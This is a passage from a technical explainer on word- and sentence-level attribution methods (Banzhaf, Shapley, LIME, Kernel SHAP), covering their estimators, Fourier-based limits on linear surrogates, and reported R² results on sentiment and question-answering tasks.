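2. Add its opposite, which keeps exactly the features that the first mask removes.
3. Repeat until the sample has the desired size.
4. Run the model on every mask.
5. Fit the outputs by least squares, with +½ for each feature present and −½ for each feature missing.

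Pairing each mask with its opposite reduces noise in the fitted weights. Some parts of the output are the same for both masks, such as a constant or an effect that depends only on whether two words are in the same state (both present or both missing). In the regression, every feature changes sign between the two masks, so these shared parts cancel.

### Why the estimators differ in accuracy

The three-word example shows where the errors come from. It has only eight masks, so sampling isn't necessary, but suppose we run the model 600 times on masks drawn at random with replacement. The table gives the typical error (one standard deviation) of each estimate. The regression here includes a constant and doesn't pair the masks.

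| Word | Simple Monte Carlo | MSR | Regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| good | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| truly | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| not | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Simple Monte Carlo estimates the attributions of "good" and "not" poorly because their effects vary so much across contexts. "Not" changes the output by anything from 0 to −4, and its estimate uses only a sixth of the 600 runs for each side of the comparison, with and without the word. MSR uses all 600 runs for each word, but the presence or absence of the other words adds noise to both the mean output with the word and the mean without it. Regression removes the part of this noise that a linear surrogate can predict.

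In a long text without interactions, simple Monte Carlo needs fewer runs than MSR. Suppose 100 words each add the same amount to the output. Simple Monte Carlo is exact after two runs per word, or 200 in total, because the outputs with and without a word always differ by that word's weight. MSR needs about 9,900 runs to get the typical error down to a tenth of a word's weight, because the other 99 words also change the output from run to run. Regression needs only 101 suitable masks to recover all the weights exactly.

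This dependence on the value function may explain why two published comparisons disagree. Wang and Jia compared MSR with simple Monte Carlo on ten synthetic data points, few enough to compute the exact Banzhaf values. They were valuing training data, so each "feature" was a training example and the output was the accuracy of a logistic regression trained on the chosen examples. MSR's error fell much faster, and its estimates varied less over five runs.

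Liu, Witter and colleagues got the opposite order on eight tabular datasets, such as medical records and credit applications. They explained predictions from XGBoost, a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. An algorithm can compute the exact Banzhaf values for this kind of model, even with hundreds of features. Each estimator used 20 model runs per feature. The table shows the median squared error over 50 repetitions, relative to the squared size of the true values, for four of the datasets.

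| Dataset | Features | Simple Monte Carlo | MSR | Kernel Banzhaf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.0173 | 0.0368 | 0.0006 |
| German credit | 20 | 0.0158 | 0.0511 | 0.0009 |
| Breast cancer | 100 | 0.0114 | 0.0533 | 0.0005 |
| Android malware | 241 | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.0012 |

For the breast cancer data, taking square roots gives errors of about 11%, 23% and 2% of the size of the true values. Kernel Banzhaf also had the lowest error on neural networks in tests on four smaller datasets.

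Liu, Witter and colleagues remark that Wang and Jia showed faster convergence, which doesn't necessarily mean better accuracy. That can't be the whole explanation, because the test on ten data points did compare estimates with exact values. A more likely reason is that a training example's effect on accuracy depends heavily on which other examples are present, whereas the effects of features on a tabular prediction are closer to additive. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, likewise note that MSR's variance grows with the square of the outputs. Their estimator, ProxySHAP, applies MSR only to the errors of a fitted surrogate.

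Kernel Banzhaf was generally the best at ranking the top fifth of the features, but simple Monte Carlo was better at ranking all of them. Many features had values close to zero, and simple Monte Carlo measures these very precisely because it takes the direct difference between two runs. With a lot of random noise added to the outputs, Kernel Banzhaf was no more accurate than MSR.

None of these experiments used text. The argument for regression should still apply to text, since it depends on how the masks are drawn, not on what the features are. But the size of regression's advantage depends on how close the model's output is to a sum of individual feature effects, and the output of a language model answering a question may be much further from such a sum than that of a credit-scoring model.

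### How many masks a good fit needs

When a regression uses many more masks than features, the typical error of each weight is about $2\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of masks and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the surrogate's errors. Interactions between features increase $\sigma$, so they lower the best $R^2$ a linear surrogate can reach and make its weights harder to estimate.

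Liu, Witter and colleagues prove a guarantee with the same structure. The number of masks has to grow slightly faster than the number of features, and the error is proportional to $\gamma$, the ratio of the part of the output that the linear fit misses to the part it captures. If the fit misses nothing, Kernel Banzhaf recovers the values exactly. The median $\gamma$ was around 100 on the datasets small enough for it to be computed. Their regression has no constant term, so $\gamma$ counts the average output as part of what the fit misses, and a value of 100 doesn't imply that the features explain only 1% of the variation.

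In their main experiments, Kang and colleagues draw 31,488 masks for texts with 93 to 215 features and 43,008 for the longest reviews, which have up to about 2,000 words. With 31,488 masks, the error of a weight is about 1% of $\sigma$. For a text of 150 words, estimation error then reduces the surrogate's accuracy very little, so a low $R^2$ in that setting comes mostly from leaving out interactions.

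They also test smaller samples, down to 2,688 masks for the longest reviews. The fit has nearly 2,000 weights, so with so few masks ordinary least squares would fit a lot of noise. The ridge penalty matters much more here, and a poor score could come from having too few masks as well as from interactions.

### Noise in the outputs

Wang and Jia prefer the Banzhaf value because its rankings are robust to noise in the model outputs, which is separate from sampling error. In data valuation, these outputs are noisy because training a neural network twice on the same data gives two slightly different models. Wang and Jia prove that, within a family of values that includes the Shapley value and leave-one-out (the effect of removing only one item), the Banzhaf value tolerates the most noise in the worst case before two clearly different items swap ranks. This is because it weights all subsets equally.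 A value that depends heavily on a few subsets can change its ranking if the outputs for those subsets are wrong.

One experiment computed values for 20 training images, five of them mislabeled, and repeated the training five times with different random seeds. The average rank correlation between repetitions was 0.86 for the Banzhaf value, 0.04 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for leave-one-out.

Little of this advantage applies directly to text, because the model stays fixed while we mask its input and the log-probability of a stored answer involves no random draws. The advantage is more relevant when the output is random, for example if the method samples a new answer for every mask.

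### Keeping more or less of the text

Drawing masks uniformly is the same as tossing a fair coin for every feature. A weighted Banzhaf value uses a biased coin that keeps each feature with probability $p$:

$$\text{Banzhaf}_i(p) = \sum_{S} p^{|S|} (1-p)^{n-1-|S|} \big[ f(S \text{ and } i) - f(S) \big]$$

With $p = 0.5$, this is the ordinary Banzhaf value. As $p$ approaches 1, the other features are nearly always present, and the value approaches the leave-one-out effect. As $p$ approaches 0, the value approaches the effect of the feature alone. Averaging the value uniformly over $p$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value.

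The estimators hardly change. If we draw the masks with the biased coin, the features are still independent, so both the difference of means and the linear regression give the weighted Banzhaf value. Wang and Jia say that only the ordinary Banzhaf value has an efficient MSR estimator, but by this argument the weighted versions have one too.

If a fair coin decides whether to keep each word of a 100-word text, nearly all copies keep between 40 and 60 words. If each word is kept with probability $p = 0.9$, nearly all copies keep between 84 and 96. Those copies are much easier to read and closer to the model's usual inputs. Under LIME's default weighting, copies keep about 70% of the distinct words on average, but they vary widely in length.

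Like LIME's bandwidth, the choice of $p$ can change an explanation completely. This table gives the weights for "not truly good" at three values of $p$, with the $R^2$ of the best linear surrogate on masks drawn with the same $p$.

| $p$ | good | truly | not | $R^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.71 | 0.11 | −0.39 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −1.75 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.71 | −2.79 | 0.89 |

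At $p = 0.1$, "good" usually appears alone, and it gets nearly all the credit. At $p = 0.9$, "not" and "truly" are usually present, and adding "good" to them leaves the output at 0, so "good" gets almost nothing. "Truly" gets a high weight because adding it to "not good" raises the output from −2 to 0.

The surrogate also fits much better at $p = 0.9$, because most of those copies lack at most one of the three words, so a linear surrogate has few combinations to predict. In a review of 100 words, though, the same $p$ removes about ten words at once, so many interactions between them are still possible. A higher $p$ also makes the weights harder to estimate, because fewer masks omit any given word. For surrogate errors of the same size, $p = 0.9$ requires about 2.8 times as many masks as $p = 0.5$ to estimate the weights equally well.

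## What mathematical analysis shows about linear explanations

It is hard to tell when an attribution for a large language model is wrong, because nobody knows the correct explanation of the model's prediction. For a very small model the correct explanation is obvious, so Mardaoui and Garreau worked out what LIME returns for models such as "output 1 if the review contains the word *food*". Their results are mostly favourable. Writing a model's output as a sum of interactions leads to less favourable results, which show that there is a limit to how well any set of word weights can do.

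### LIME on models simple enough to check

As the number of masked copies grows, LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values that depend only on the model, the text and the settings. Mardaoui and Garreau prove this for any model with bounded output, provided LIME keeps all the words and applies no ridge penalty. The classifiers they study take word scores as input, but the proof relies only on the output being bounded and the copies being drawn independently, so it also covers the probability that a language model assigns to a class.

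The proof comes with a sample size. For a model that outputs probabilities, the coefficients are within $\epsilon$ of their limits, with probability at least $1 - \eta$, once the number of copies exceeds a constant times

$$d^9 \, e^{10/\nu^2} \, \frac{\log(8d/\eta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of distinct words and $\nu$ is the bandwidth. Doubling the number of words multiplies this by more than 500. With the default bandwidth and a review of 29 distinct words, the full formula requires more than $10^{90}$ copies, so it guarantees nothing about the 5,000 that the package draws.

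In practice, LIME needs far fewer copies than the proof requires. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times on Yelp reviews with the default settings, and the coefficients clustered around the predicted limits. The match was no worse for a review with 52 distinct words than for one with 29. With only 50 copies, the coefficients varied greatly from run to run. Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that their proof overstates the requirement by several powers of $d$. The usual large-sample formula for regression errors also suggests this, because the error of a single coefficient hardly depends on the number of words if there are many more copies than words and the surrogate's errors stay the same size.

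They also prove that the coefficients are linear in the model, meaning that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its LIME explanation is the average of the trees' explanations. This property holds when the surrogate is fitted on every word, but it can fail when the package keeps only the top ten, because the ten words chosen for the combined model may differ from those chosen for the individual models.

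For a classifier that multiplies each word's TF-IDF (a frequency-based score) by a weight and adds up the results, LIME should return coefficients close to those products. Mardaoui and Garreau find that each coefficient is about 1.36 times the corresponding product. For this result, they assume a very wide bandwidth, a long text and no word that dominates the scores, though the formula also matched their runs with the default bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 0.05, it overestimated the coefficients.

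The factor differs from 1 because the classifier rescales its scores after every deletion, so a word contributes more in a shortened copy than in the original. Without the rescaling, the output would be a sum of word effects, and LIME would recover each effect exactly. The factor is the same for every word, so it does not change their ranking.

The most interesting model in the analysis is a small decision tree, because it contains interactions. It outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. For a long review that contains all three words, the formulas give "food" a coefficient of about 0.57 and each of the other two about 0.20 at the default bandwidth. All other words get coefficients close to zero. LIME therefore finds the three words that matter and ranks them sensibly. Removing one word at a time would find none of them, since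 the output stays at 1 whichever word is missing.

A reader cannot tell from the coefficients that "about" and "everything" affect the prediction only when both are present. Mardaoui and Garreau also could not prove that a word the model ignores gets a coefficient of exactly zero, although Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg had earlier proved this for the version of LIME that explains tabular data. For text, the formulas for products of word indicators show only that such coefficients shrink as the text gets longer, at least with a wide bandwidth.

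### The Fourier expansion

To find out how much a linear surrogate misses, we need to separate the effects of single features from the effects of combinations. The Fourier expansion does this for any value function. It uses one parity function for each subset $T$ of the features, which equals +1 if the mask keeps an even number of the features in $T$ and −1 if it keeps an odd number. Every value function is a weighted sum of these parity functions:

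$$f(m) = \sum_{T} F(T)\,(-1)^{\text{number of features of } T \text{ kept by } m}$$

The weight $F(T)$ is the Fourier coefficient of $T$. It equals the output for each mask times the parity function, averaged over all $2^n$ masks. The coefficient of the empty set is the average output.

Suppose we can mask only "never" and "fails" in the review "Her acting never fails to impress". Let the sentiment scores be 3 with both words, −2 with only "never", −3 with only "fails" and 2 with neither. These numbers are invented, but they have the pattern we expect from a double negative.

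| Words kept | Output | Parity of "never" | Parity of "fails" | Parity of the pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Only "never" | −2 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Only "fails" | −3 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Neither | 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Fourier coefficient | | −0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The average output is 0, so the expansion has only two terms. For the full review, these terms sum to the correct output, $(-0.5)(-1) + (2.5)(+1) = 3$.

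Kang and colleagues show that the Banzhaf value of feature $i$ is $-2F(\{i\})$. The sign is negative because the parity function is −1 when the feature is present. More generally, they show that multiplying the coefficient $F(T)$ by $(-2)^{|T|}$ gives the interaction among the features in $T$, averaged over all subsets of the other features. In the example, "never" has a Banzhaf value of 1, "fails" has a Banzhaf value of 0, and their interaction is $4 \times 2.5 = 10$.

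The Banzhaf value thus depends on a single coefficient. The Shapley value mixes in some of the higher ones, as Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) show in *ProxySPEX*:

$$\text{Shapley}_i = -2 \sum_{\substack{T \text{ containing } i \\ |T| \text{ odd}}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

An interaction between two features contributes equally to a feature's Shapley and Banzhaf values, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. In the earlier example "not truly good", the Shapley value of "good" was 0.83 and its Banzhaf value was 0.75. The whole difference comes from the coefficient for the interaction among all three words.

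### How well any linear surrogate can predict

Different parity functions are uncorrelated when all masks have equal weight, for the same reason that single features are. The variance of the output is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the constant. A linear surrogate can match the constant and the coefficients of single features, but it has nothing to match the others with. The highest $R^2$ that any linear surrogate can reach is

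$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\sum_i F(\{i\})^2}{\sum_{T \neq \emptyset} F(T)^2}$$

and the Banzhaf values reach it, as the earlier least-squares argument implies. For the double negative, this is $0.25 / (0.25 + 6.25)$, or 0.04. A linear surrogate can explain only 4% of the variation, however many masks we use to fit it.

The limit has a simple form when an output requires several features at once. Suppose the output is 1 if all $k$ of them are present and 0 otherwise, like an answer that requires $k$ different facts. The output is the product $m_1 m_2 \cdots m_k$, and each $m_i$ equals one half minus half the parity function of feature $i$. Multiplying out the product gives $2^k$ terms, one for each subset of the $k$ features, and every coefficient has size $1/2^k$. One term is the constant and $k$ terms belong to single features, so

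$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{k}{2^k - 1}.$$

Other features in the text that have no effect don't change this. The limit is also the same if any one of the $k$ features is enough. The output is then $1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} (1 - m_i)$, which changes some signs in the expansion but not the sizes of the coefficients.

| Features all needed, or any one enough | Banzhaf value of each | Highest linear $R^2$ | Highest $R^2$ with pairs added |
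| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The last column follows from a more general result. Kang and colleagues prove that the best surrogate with interactions up to a given order leaves unexplained exactly the variance of the higher-order terms. With four features, a surrogate with pairwise interactions has four single-feature terms and six pair terms, so it can match 10 of the 15 non-constant terms.

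An exclusive-or is the worst case because its output depends only on whether the number of features present is odd or even, which makes it a parity function plus a constant. The limit is then 0, and adding interactions doesn't help until the surrogate has a term containing all $k$ features. The double negative is close to an exclusive-or of two words.

In real text, some words also affect the output on their own, and a linear surrogate can predict these effects. If ten other words each add 0.1 to the output that needs three features, the highest linear $R^2$ rises from 0.43 to 0.53, although the interaction is as strong as before. We therefore can't infer the type of interaction from a measured $R^2$, including the linear scores of 0.29 to 0.84 that Kang and colleagues report.

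### Why both words of a double negative can look positive

The Banzhaf value of "never" is small and positive, and that of "fails" is zero. Removing each word on its own from the full review gives much larger values. Without "never" the sentiment score drops from 3 to −3, and without "fails" it drops to −2, so the words get 6 and 5.

The Fourier coefficients account for the difference. In terms of the expansion, the effect of removing feature $i$ from the full text is

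$$2 \sum_{T \text{ containing } i} (-1)^{|T|} F(T).$$

In the linear explanation, each word's coefficient is its Banzhaf value, which is the average change in the score from adding that word across all contexts. For example, adding "never" lowers the score by 4 if "fails" is absent and raises it by 6 if "fails" is present, so its Banzhaf value is 1. The interaction between the two words is 10, the difference between these two effects. It counts in full when both words are present, but averaging over contexts adds only half of it, 5, to each word's coefficient.

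LIME lies between the two. For a phrase like this in a long review whose other words have no effect, its default weighting gives about 2.3 for "never" and 1.3 for "fails". A narrower bandwidth moves the coefficients towards 6 and 5, and a wider one moves them towards 1 and 0. LIME can mark "fails" as a positive word even without sampling error, because the copies that keep most of the review usually keep "never" too.

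None of these pairs of weights correctly predicts the effect of every possible removal. Removing both words lowers the score by 1, from 3 to 2. Weights of 6 and 5 predict a drop of 11, and LIME's coefficients predict a drop of 3.6. The Banzhaf values correctly predict the drop of 1, but they also predict that removing "fails" alone doesn't change the score, when it turns the review negative.

Influence, a different score for each word, would at least show that "fails" matters. A feature's influence is the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of every subset that contains it. Butler and colleagues include it in their table of quantities that can be computed from the Fourier expansion. "Never" has an influence of 6.5 and "fails" has 6.25, out of a total variance of 6.5. But influence has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a word pushed the output up or down.

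### Needed features and duplicates

The double negative is an extreme case. In question answering, it is more common for an answer to need several sentences together, or for several sentences to duplicate each other. In both cases the output is 1 for the full text and 0 when all of those sentences are missing. The table gives the attribution of each sentence. The LIME values are for a long text, the default bandwidth and a fit that keeps every feature.

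| | Single removal | LIME | Banzhaf | Shapley |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two sentences, both needed | 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two sentences, either enough | 0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three sentences, all needed | 1 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Three sentences, any one enough | 0 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Removing one sentence at a time gives full credit to every needed sentence and none to duplicates, so someone relying on it would conclude that a fact stated twice had no effect on the answer. Banzhaf and Shapley values don't distinguish needed sentences from duplicates, as with the card and the keys earlier. LIME's coefficients do differ between the two cases, but a reader who sees two coefficients of 0.37 can't tell whether the sentences are duplicates, because two unrelated sentences that each add 0.37 would get the same coefficients.

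The same confusion arises more widely. Any rule with outputs of 0 and 1 can be paired with a second rule that outputs 1 exactly when the first outputs 0 on the opposite mask. The two rules always have the same Banzhaf values, because each change in one rule's output matches a change in the other's. For example, Mardaoui and Garreau's tree outputs 1 when the text contains "food" or both "about" and "everything". The second rule outputs 1 when the text contains "food" and at least one of the other two words. In both rules, "food" has a Banzhaf value of 0.75 and the other words have 0.25 each, with a linear $R^2$ of 0.73. Yet deleting "food" from the full text changes the output only under the second rule.

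Running the model on a few extra masks can distinguish needed sentences from duplicates. For the sentences in the table, it is enough to remove each one from the full text and then keep each one alone. Removing a needed sentence has a large effect, but keeping it alone has none. The reverse is true of duplicates. These two tests may not be enough when the interactions are more complicated or when a sentence makes no sense by itself.

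### No explanation is best on every set of masks

The disagreement between LIME, Banzhaf values and single removal follows from a general result. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular explanation methods all fit a simple model to the original one and differ only in which perturbed inputs they use and how they measure error. LIME, Kernel SHAP and single removal all use masks and squared error but weight the masks differently.

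Han and colleagues prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate of the chosen type can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one set of perturbed inputs, there is another set on which its worst error is at least $d$. This follows from the definition of $d$, because every surrogate has an error of at least $d$ on some input, and so on any set that contains that input its worst error is at least $d$.

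We can see this in the double negative. A linear surrogate can't represent the interaction of 10, so the absolute values of its errors over the four masks must sum to at least 10, and at least one error must be 2.5 or more in size. The Banzhaf surrogate is wrong by 2.5 on every mask. A surrogate with weights 6 and 5 and a constant of −8 is exactly right for the full review and for both single removals, but wrong by 10 when both words are missing. The $R^2$ of this second surrogate over the four masks is −2.8. It is still the better choice for a reader who wants to know about small changes to the review, while the Banzhaf surrogate is better for one who wants to know about all four versions.

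If the model is itself linear in the features, however, $d$ is zero and a single explanation can be right everywhere. Han and colleagues require at minimum that, when the model is simple enough, a method recovers it exactly. LIME and Banzhaf regression meet this requirement when the inputs are masks. The theorem also doesn't show whether the inputs with large errors matter to anyone. For a 100-word review, a surrogate may do badly only on copies with almost all the words removed.

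The choice of perturbations also affects how methods score in tests. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then changed the features that each method ranked as least important. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP and single removal were among the best methods. When they added random noise instead, two gradient-based methods did best. The data were numerical, not text, but the same problem arises with masks. A test on uniform masks favours the Banzhaf surrogate, while one on lightly edited copies would favour weights fitted to such copies.

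### The conflict between matching the total and predicting other masks

Shapley values, unlike Banzhaf values, sum to the total change in output. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) show the drawback of this property in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*. They call an explanation efficient if its surrogate exactly matches the model's output on the input it explains, and consistent if the same surrogate applies to every input, including every masked copy. They prove that no method can always be both and still produce simple surrogates. A single surrogate that matched the model exactly on every input would be identical to the model, so it couldn't be simple if the model is complex.

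In one example, a doctor uses an AI system to choose an insulin dose. The system recommends 4 units and attributes 1 unit to test result A, 1 to B and 2 to C. The doctor asks what the dose would be without C and expects 2 units. The system recommends 3, attributing 1.5 units each to A and B. In both explanations the attributions add up to the recommended dose, but the first did not correctly predict the dose without C.

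Zhang and colleagues also quantify the trade-off. Suppose we divide the masks into groups and fit a separate surrogate to each. The total error of these surrogates, plus the total amount by which they differ from their average, is at least the error of the best single surrogate. In the double negative, we could fit one surrogate to the masks that keep "fails" and another to the masks that don't. Both would be exact, but "never" would have a weight of 6 in one and −4 in the other, so the reader would have to learn the interaction from the difference between the two explanations.

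*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down which models could have produced it, in a precise sense from learning theory. By this standard, Shapley-based explanations are not informative about decision trees in general. This is consistent with the result of Mardaoui and Garreau, who start from a known small tree and show that LIME highlights the right words. Working out the tree from the weights is much harder, as the two rules about "food" illustrate.

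Linear explanations also have errors that don't come from interactions. Zhang and colleagues explained a classifier of IMDb reviews with sentences as features, and compared the Fourier coefficients of each surrogate with those of the classifier for all subsets of up to three sentences. The sum of squared differences was 5.34 for LIME and 1.39 for SHAP. Because both surrogates are linear, they miss the same terms for pairs and triples, which can account for at most 1.39 of either figure. At least 3.95 of LIME's 5.34, or about three quarters, must therefore come from its constant and its weights for single sentences, which a linear surrogate could have matched. A likely reason is that LIME fits copies close to the original, while this comparison weights all masks equally. That can't fully explain the gap, because SHAP doesn't weight masks equally either, and Kang and colleagues found that LIME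 did far better than SHAP on uniform masks of film reviews. The two studies used different features and different versions of the methods, so those choices can matter as much as the missing interactions.

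## Predicting the model's output under random masks: results on sentiment and question answering

The highest $R^2$ a linear surrogate can reach is anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on how strongly the features interact. Kang and colleagues measured the $R^2$ of LIME, Banzhaf and SHAP on 360 texts in a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper mainly introduces SPEX, a surrogate that includes interactions, and uses the other three methods, which have one weight per feature, as baselines. The baseline scores show how far a language model's output departs from a sum of separate effects.

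### Texts, models and masks

The sentiment test used 152 IMDb reviews and eight from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Kang and colleagues sorted them by length into eight groups of 20, from 8–15 words up to 1,024–2,047 words. The classifier was DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, further trained on sentiment.

The question-answering tests used 100 examples from HotpotQA, with sentences as features, and 100 from DROP, with words as features. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 2024 Meta model with about three billion parameters, was instructed to answer the questions as briefly as possible. In all three tests, a placeholder for an unknown word replaced each removed feature.

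For each text, every method learned from the same number of masked copies, ranging from 16,128 for the shortest texts to 43,008 for the longest. This exceeds the number of possible masks for any text with up to 14 features. A text of eight words, for example, has only 256. Sampling error should also be small for long reviews, because by the usual regression formula, estimating 1,500 weights from 43,008 masks lowers $R^2$ by only about 0.01. The Banzhaf scores should therefore be very close to the highest that any linear surrogate could reach on these texts.

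The table gives the average $R^2$ for each length group, measured on 10,000 random test masks per text.

| Task and features | Number of features | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, words | 8–15 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| | 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| | 32–63 | 0.67 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| | 64–127 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| | 128–255 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| | 256–511 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
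| | 512–1,023 | 0.61 | 0.61 | −4.78 |
| | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| | 16–31 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| | 32–63 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| | 64–127 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| DROP, words | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| | 64–127 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| | 128–255 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| | 256–511 | 0.43 | 0.44 | −5.29 |
| | 512–1,023 | 0.46 | 0.48 | −0.23 |

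On sentiment, LIME and Banzhaf predict most of the variation in the model's output at every length. Their scores fall as reviews get longer, mostly among the shorter reviews. Banzhaf's score drops by 0.16 between 8–15 and 32–63 words, but by only 0.09 over the next thirty-fold increase in length. On question answering, the two methods usually predict less than half of the variation, and their scores tend to rise with length. SHAP's score is below zero in 11 of the 17 groups.

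### Why LIME and Banzhaf score almost the same

LIME and Banzhaf have the same score to two decimals in 11 groups and differ by at most 0.02 in five others, which is surprising because they weight masks differently.

The most likely explanation is that Kang and colleagues fitted their LIME baseline to uniformly drawn masks, as they did for Banzhaf. In that case LIME's weighting would have little effect in a long text, because nearly every mask keeps about half of the features and so gets a similar weight. The table shows this for the LIME package's default bandwidth.

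| Features in the text | Share kept by about 95% of uniform masks | LIME weight of those masks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20–80% | 0.09–0.92 |
| 100 | 40–60% | 0.34–0.67 |
| 1,000 | 47–53% | 0.45–0.55 |

If all copies have equal weight, LIME's regression is the same as the Banzhaf regression except for the penalty, which matters little with tens of thousands of masks. For a text with ten features, the weights are uneven, but they raise the average share of features kept only from 50% to 57%, so the two fits should still be close.

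The LIME package does not draw masks uniformly, and its weighted copies keep well over half of the words on average. Surrogates fitted to such copies should do noticeably worse on this test if the model relies on interactions. For a long text where the output is 1 if two particular features are both present and 0 otherwise, the formulas used earlier imply that the package's defaults would give an $R^2$ of about 0.62 on uniform masks, compared with 0.67 for Banzhaf. With three required features, the values would be 0.19 and 0.43. A near-tie on questions that need several facts is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

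This is an inference, because Kang and colleagues describe the baseline as a lasso regression with exponential weights that are larger for copies near the original, but do not state how they drew its masks or which bandwidth they used. The PyPI page for their released software, *Spectral Explainer*, has instructions for computing interactions but no details of the LIME baseline. If the inference is correct, the LIME column contains results for the Banzhaf regression, and running the LIME package with its defaults would probably not reproduce them.

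The one clear exception is HotpotQA with 16–31 sentences, where LIME scores 0.39 and Banzhaf 0.49. Kang and colleagues don't comment on it. $R^2$ has no lower limit, so one text can produce such a gap. If the group has 25 examples, a quarter of the total, a single text on which LIME scored −2.0 and Banzhaf 0.5 would be enough.

### Why SHAP scores below zero

Kang and colleagues call SHAP's poor results unsurprising, because Shapley values are meant to sum to the output on the full text, not to predict the output on other masks. Kernel SHAP, the version they used, gives the most weight to masks that keep very few or nearly all of the features, while the test consists almost entirely of masks in between.

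An example with invented numbers shows how this leads to such extreme scores. Suppose a review has a logit of 4 when complete and 0 when every word is masked. The Shapley values sum to 4, so SHAP's predictions for random masks average 2, whatever the individual weights are. If the classifier stays fairly confident on half a review, the true average might be 2.5, and SHAP's predictions would be 0.5 too low on average.

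This offset lowers $R^2$ more when the outputs vary less. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the offset alone limits $R^2$ to at most 0, and with 0.125, to at most −15. Outputs vary less for long texts because each word matters less and the effects of random deletions tend to cancel. If the 4 units were spread evenly over 16 words, the standard deviation would be 0.5, and over 256 words it would be 0.125. So SHAP's score can fall as texts get longer even if its offset stays the same. Adding a suitable constant to its predictions would remove the offset without changing any attributions.

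Sarpong and Commey note that Kernel SHAP's regression has no penalty, whereas the LIME and Banzhaf baselines both had one. This may also lower its scores, because without a penalty, small errors in a thousand or more weights can add up. The averages may also depend heavily on a few texts. In the group of longest reviews, nineteen scores of 0.6 and one of about −360 would produce the reported −17.31. Kang and colleagues give no medians or ranges, so we can't tell whether SHAP failed on most reviews or disastrously on a few.

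Either way, the scores are poor evidence of how well SHAP ranks words, because its ranking can be reasonable even when its surrogate is useless for predicting the model's output on half-masked text. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME and several estimators of Shapley values had comparable results on a different faithfulness measure, for question answering from five retrieved documents. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), LIME and Kernel SHAP also scored similarly on removal tests with a small decision model.

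### Why questions are harder than reviews

Length doesn't explain the difference between tasks. With 64–127 features, Banzhaf scores 0.66 on sentiment, 0.53 on HotpotQA and 0.30 on DROP.

A film review usually contains many words that express the same sentiment, and each can move the logit a little whether or not the others are present. A linear surrogate describes this situation well. A HotpotQA answer typically depends on facts from two articles, and Kang and colleagues state that all of their examples can be answered from at most three sentences. If an output required exactly two sentences, a linear surrogate could score at most 0.67, and if it required three, at most 0.43. The measured scores of 0.38 to 0.53 are roughly what we would expect if the model combines sentences, although many other kinds of interaction could produce them.

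DROP also requires combining information, but its features are words rather than sentences. To use the fact that a certain player kicked a 40-yard field goal, the model probably needs the name, the number and the words "field goal". A random mask keeps all four of these words only one time in 16, and the number is of little use without the rest. If the features were sentences, a mask would keep or remove the whole fact, and one weight could represent it. Some of DROP's low score may therefore come from using words as features. Testing the same paragraphs with sentences as features would settle this, but Kang and colleagues report no such test.

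The HotpotQA and DROP experiments use the same model and score answers in the same way. The sentiment experiment uses a different model, and its output is a logit instead of the log-probability of an answer. These differences could explain part of the gap between sentiment and the two question-answering tasks. The comparison would be cleaner if Llama classified the reviews as well.

It is less clear why the scores on questions rise with length. Additional sentences might have small separate effects, for example by distracting the model slightly, and a linear surrogate could then capture a larger share of the variation. The groups also contain different questions, and the surrogate may fit some questions better than others. If $R^2$ has a standard deviation of 0.2 between texts, an average over 25 of them has a standard error of 0.04. The rise on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.53 would then be larger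 than chance would normally produce, but the smaller steps in between could easily be noise.

### What uniform test masks miss

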